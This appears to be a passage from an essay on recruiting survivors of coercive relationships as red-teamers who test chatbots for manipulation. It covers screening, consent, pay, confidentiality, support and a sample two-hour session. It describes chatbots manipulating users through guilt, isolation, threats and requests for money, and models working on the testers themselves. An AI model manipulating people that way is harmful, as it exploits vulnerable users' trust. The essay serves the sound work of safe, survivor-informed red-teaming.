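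Paid work will attract a few people who invent a history. But many victims never report what happened, so a developer that demanded police records would lose them, and one that demanded a detailed account would put applicants through the most distressing task in the PTSD study. Kim and colleagues asked applicants to describe past experiences in the sign-up survey, but a language model can now write a convincing description. There are better options:

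- A support organisation can confirm that someone qualifies without passing on any details.
- For a general panel, the developer can ask about specific events, such as whether a partner ever controlled whom the person could see. It can mix these questions into a longer questionnaire that doesn't reveal which answers qualify.

An occasional impostor will do little damage if the developer weights raters' labels by how well they do on conversations with reliable answers.

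### The trouble with screening out the most alert

Kim and colleagues excluded applicants who reported any hyperarousal symptom. This removed only 6% of their applicants, but the same rule would probably exclude a much larger share of survivors of coercive relationships.

If hyperarousal helps people notice danger early, the screen might also remove the testers who are best at detecting manipulation. If it only makes people more suspicious, the screen might remove those who would flag almost everything.

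It is also unclear how much the screen protects participants. All 20 Korean participants had passed it, yet five had worrying reactions. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. Nobody who failed the screen took part, so we don't know whether those people would have reacted worse.

I would use screening to decide which of the three main tasks suits a person, and only rarely to exclude someone altogether.

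**Reading finished transcripts** is probably the easiest, because the reader can stop or skip ahead and the chatbot is not addressing her. It can still cause harm, as content moderation does, even though moderators also only look at what other people have made. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) warns that people who review the output of automated attacks face exposure similar to that of human red-teamers, and its authors had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. Reading also does not use a survivor's ability to provoke manipulation.

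Writing characters for a model to play does use that ability, but it can stir up memories, particularly if a survivor rereads old messages. *The LifeStories project* followed up people who had lived in Swiss infant care institutions. The researchers arranged counselling for six of them, five of whom had just looked at archived information. Rereading old messages should therefore be optional, and nobody should have to do it alone.

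Live conversation carries the most risk. A developer could reserve it for people who have already read transcripts without much trouble and who want to try it.

A clinician who does not work for the developer should discuss these options with each applicant. The clinician would ask about current danger, recent suicidal thoughts, trauma symptoms and support at home, then tell the developer only which tasks are suitable. These questions are unlikely to do much harm. *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, by Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues, reports an experiment with 871 people in which questions about trauma symptoms had at most a very small effect on distress. The participants came from the general public, so survivors could react more strongly.

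This approach would also let researchers test whether the strict screen excludes unusually good detectors. They could have people with many symptoms read transcripts, then compare their d' and false alarms with those of other survivors. If people with many symptoms are more suspicious but no better at detecting manipulation, a developer could screen strictly for live work without losing its best detectors.

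### Warnings and consent

For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 crowd-workers, 15 task designers and three representatives of crowd-work platforms how to warn workers about harmful content. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings, while some designers feared these would put people off. One worker thought it was almost impossible to avoid explicit content altogether, but felt differently about racist content, which had hurt them personally.

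A general label such as "sensitive content" is of little use to a survivor, because it could refer to gory pictures or to a chatbot that sounds like the person who manipulated her. *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research* suggests that clear notice in the recruitment adverts may have kept distress low in a survey of students in Northern Ireland. But Qian and colleagues cite evidence that some warnings make people more anxious beforehand, especially people who have experienced trauma. A list of themes without sample messages seems a reasonable compromise. It might mention guilt, threats to leave, isolation from family and requests for money.

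Testers should be able to rule out any theme on the list. A survivor may then avoid the conversations she is best able to judge, so researchers should record these as skipped and report how many there were. Counting them as conversations she didn't flag would underestimate her ability to detect manipulation.

Some survivors have learned to avoid trouble by going along with others, so they may agree too readily to take part. A facilitator can make it easier to refuse by asking again halfway through whether they want to continue, and by treating stopping as an ordinary choice that needs no explanation. Testers should also give separate permission for each use of their work. For example, a tester may be happy for a developer to use her conversation to test a model, but not to publish it or train new models on it.

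### Pay, benefits and credit

Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Qian and colleagues paid $30 for a one-hour discussion with no harmful content. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a major funder, publishes guidance on paying patients and members of the public who help with research. Powell, Szilassy and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting a consensus process for survivors of domestic abuse and child maltreatment*, paid more than the guidelines recommend because of what they were asking survivors to share. A developer that hires survivors for their expertise should pay them what it pays other outside specialists.

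High pay can be an undue inducement, meaning an offer so attractive that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. This is a concern for someone who has just lost her savings. But people who badly need money will often accept low pay too, and face the same risk for less. It is better to keep the risk low enough that someone who didn't need the money might still accept it, and to pay in full when people stop early, as Kim and colleagues promised to do. A developer could go further and pay before the session starts.

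Bonuses for successful attacks would give testers a reason to continue when they are distressed, and bonuses for flagged messages would encourage false alarms.

Extra income can reduce welfare benefits. If a benefit falls by 55 pence for every pound earned, a £100 payment leaves the tester with £45, and some benefits stop above a certain income. Vouchers may count as income too. The developer should offer to pay for independent benefits advice before anyone accepts, and let people spread the work out or take part unpaid. It should also ask where to send the money, since a former partner may still have access to a joint account.

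Some survivors will want public credit and others will need to stay anonymous, so a developer can offer a choice between a real name, a pseudonym and no mention, and let people change their minds before publication. A confidential letter describing the work would help those who want to do more of it. Paid testing could also help survivors gain the work experience expected of testers under the European Code of Practice.

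### Keeping the list of testers safe

Fraudsters already trade lists of past victims. A leaked list of testers would be especially useful for recovery scams, because the scammer could mention the study to sound genuine. For someone who has left a violent partner, a leak could reveal where she lives or that she has talked about him.

The simplest way to protect survivors is for the support organisation to keep their names and make the payments, so that the developer sees only code numbers. Invitations and the payment descriptions on bank statements should use neutral wording, because other people may see them. The organisation will need money for good security, since a small charity may be easier to hack than a large AI company.

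Removing names from transcripts is not enough, because a survivor who plays herself may mention a town, a church or a child's illness that a former partner would recognise. This is another reason for testers to invent a character. Someone should also check every conversation for identifying details before it goes into a dataset.

In Powell and colleagues' project, some survivors feared that what they told a counsellor could become evidence in a family court case. Facilitators should therefore keep few notes and tell people in advance what a facilitator would have to disclose. In online sessions, someone off-camera may also be listening.

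Confidentiality agreements should cover the model's weaknesses but not the tester's own experience. A survivor whose partner forbade her to talk to friends should be free to tell them why work upset her. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers from different companies could meet to discuss how the work affects them without revealing technical secrets.

### When the model works on the tester

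Testers can be manipulated even while they are looking for manipulation. To stop testers from taking a chatbot's insults as society's opinion of them, Kim and colleagues recommend teaching them beforehand how a model produces text and why a confident answer may still be wrong. Survivors should also avoid asking the model for advice about their own money, health or relationships during a test. For long tests, it would be sensible to have someone else read the conversation each day and ask the tester whether her opinion of the chatbot has changed.

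Pendse and colleagues suggest other protections used in comparable jobs. Actors "de-role" after a performance by deliberately separating themselves from the character, and then talk about how it felt. Red-teamers could do the same and use a separate account for each role. Social work managers can vary caseloads so that nobody deals with the same kind of distress all day. Journalists who work with traumatic images learn to notice their own early signs of strain, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. These suggestions are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues did not test whether they help red-teamers.

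Testers should have support afterwards from other testers as well as professionals. In one study of content moderators, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't mean that it is useless. Moderators also worried that counsellors would report back to their employer, so a tester's counsellor should be independent of the developer. Nobody used the counsellor whom Powell and colleagues provided for their later workshops, but survivors said that having one available was reassuring.

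### Presence without power

A developer could do all of this and still involve survivors only for publicity. It might invite a few of them for a day, ignore what they find and advertise that survivors tested its chatbot. Kim and colleagues ask who benefits from such inclusion.

Powell and colleagues found that simply having survivors in the room can achieve little. For their first workshops, they aimed to recruit as many survivors as researchers and practitioners, and seated survivors in pairs so that none would be the only survivor at a table. But some professionals dismissed what the survivors said or imposed their own theories on it, and academics argued with each other in ways that left survivors out. The first workshop had more than 50 participants, too many for the organisers to intervene effectively.

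The researchers then set up two survivor advisory groups and spent four months planning the next round. The new workshops had at most 24 people, an independent facilitator and rules about taking turns. Everyone had to sign a set of principles that gave experience and professional expertise equal value. Survivors could use pseudonyms and learned in advance who would attend. The researchers call this approach trauma-informed, meaning that it puts safety and trust first and tries to avoid retraumatising people. Afterwards, survivors reported that they had felt able to speak in front of professionals, some for the first time.

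Being heard in a workshop still doesn't change a product, and developers can ignore even expert testers, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o. Survivors would have real influence if a developer agreed in writing to the following:

- Survivors help choose what to test and how to define manipulation before testing begins.
- The developer answers every serious finding by a fixed date and explains any decision not to act.
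- If survivors disagree with that decision, an outside reviewer examines the finding before the model's release.
- Survivors can publish a short dissent and refuse to let the developer mention them in its advertising.

I would not give survivors a veto over the release itself, because nobody has shown that they judge manipulation more accurately than other people, and future users also have a stake in the decision. But a developer that rejects all four conditions probably wants survivors' approval more than their help.

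### A sample two-hour session

This plan is for a session with one survivor, held online or at a support organisation's office. An independent facilitator runs the session, and a counsellor is on call. The survivor has already been paid and has chosen which themes to avoid.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator checks that she has privacy, agrees on a signal for ending the call quickly and reminds her that she can stop. She rates her distress from 0 to 10. |
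| 10–25 | The facilitator explains how a model produces text. She practises on one manipulative and one harmless conversation and finds out whether she was right. |
| 25–50 | She reads four short conversations, some manipulative and some harmless. She marks where she first became suspicious, rates each conversation and gives her reasons. |
| 50–60 | They take a break. She rates her distress again and chooses to read more, try a live conversation or stop. |
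| 60–85 | She reads four more conversations or, if the clinician has approved it, chats with the model as an invented character. |
| 85–95 | She closes the test account. If she played a character, she names some differences between the character and herself. She can do a breathing exercise or simply rest. |
| 95–110 | They discuss what she noticed, including replies in which the chatbot behaved well. She suggests changes to the rating form. |
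| 110–120 | She rates her distress a last time, and they agree on a safe way to contact her. The facilitator explains how to reach the counsellor and other testers. |

She spends at most 50 minutes on the main test conversations, in two blocks with a break between. If her distress rating rises by three points or reaches seven, the facilitator pauses the session and offers to call the counsellor. These limits are a starting point, and the survivors who advise the project should help revise them after the first few sessions.

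The facilitator contacts her the next day, a week later and a month later, because some reactions take time to appear. The developer tells her within 30 days what it did about her findings. She should have at least a few days off before another session, and the facilitator should ask her again whether she wants one.
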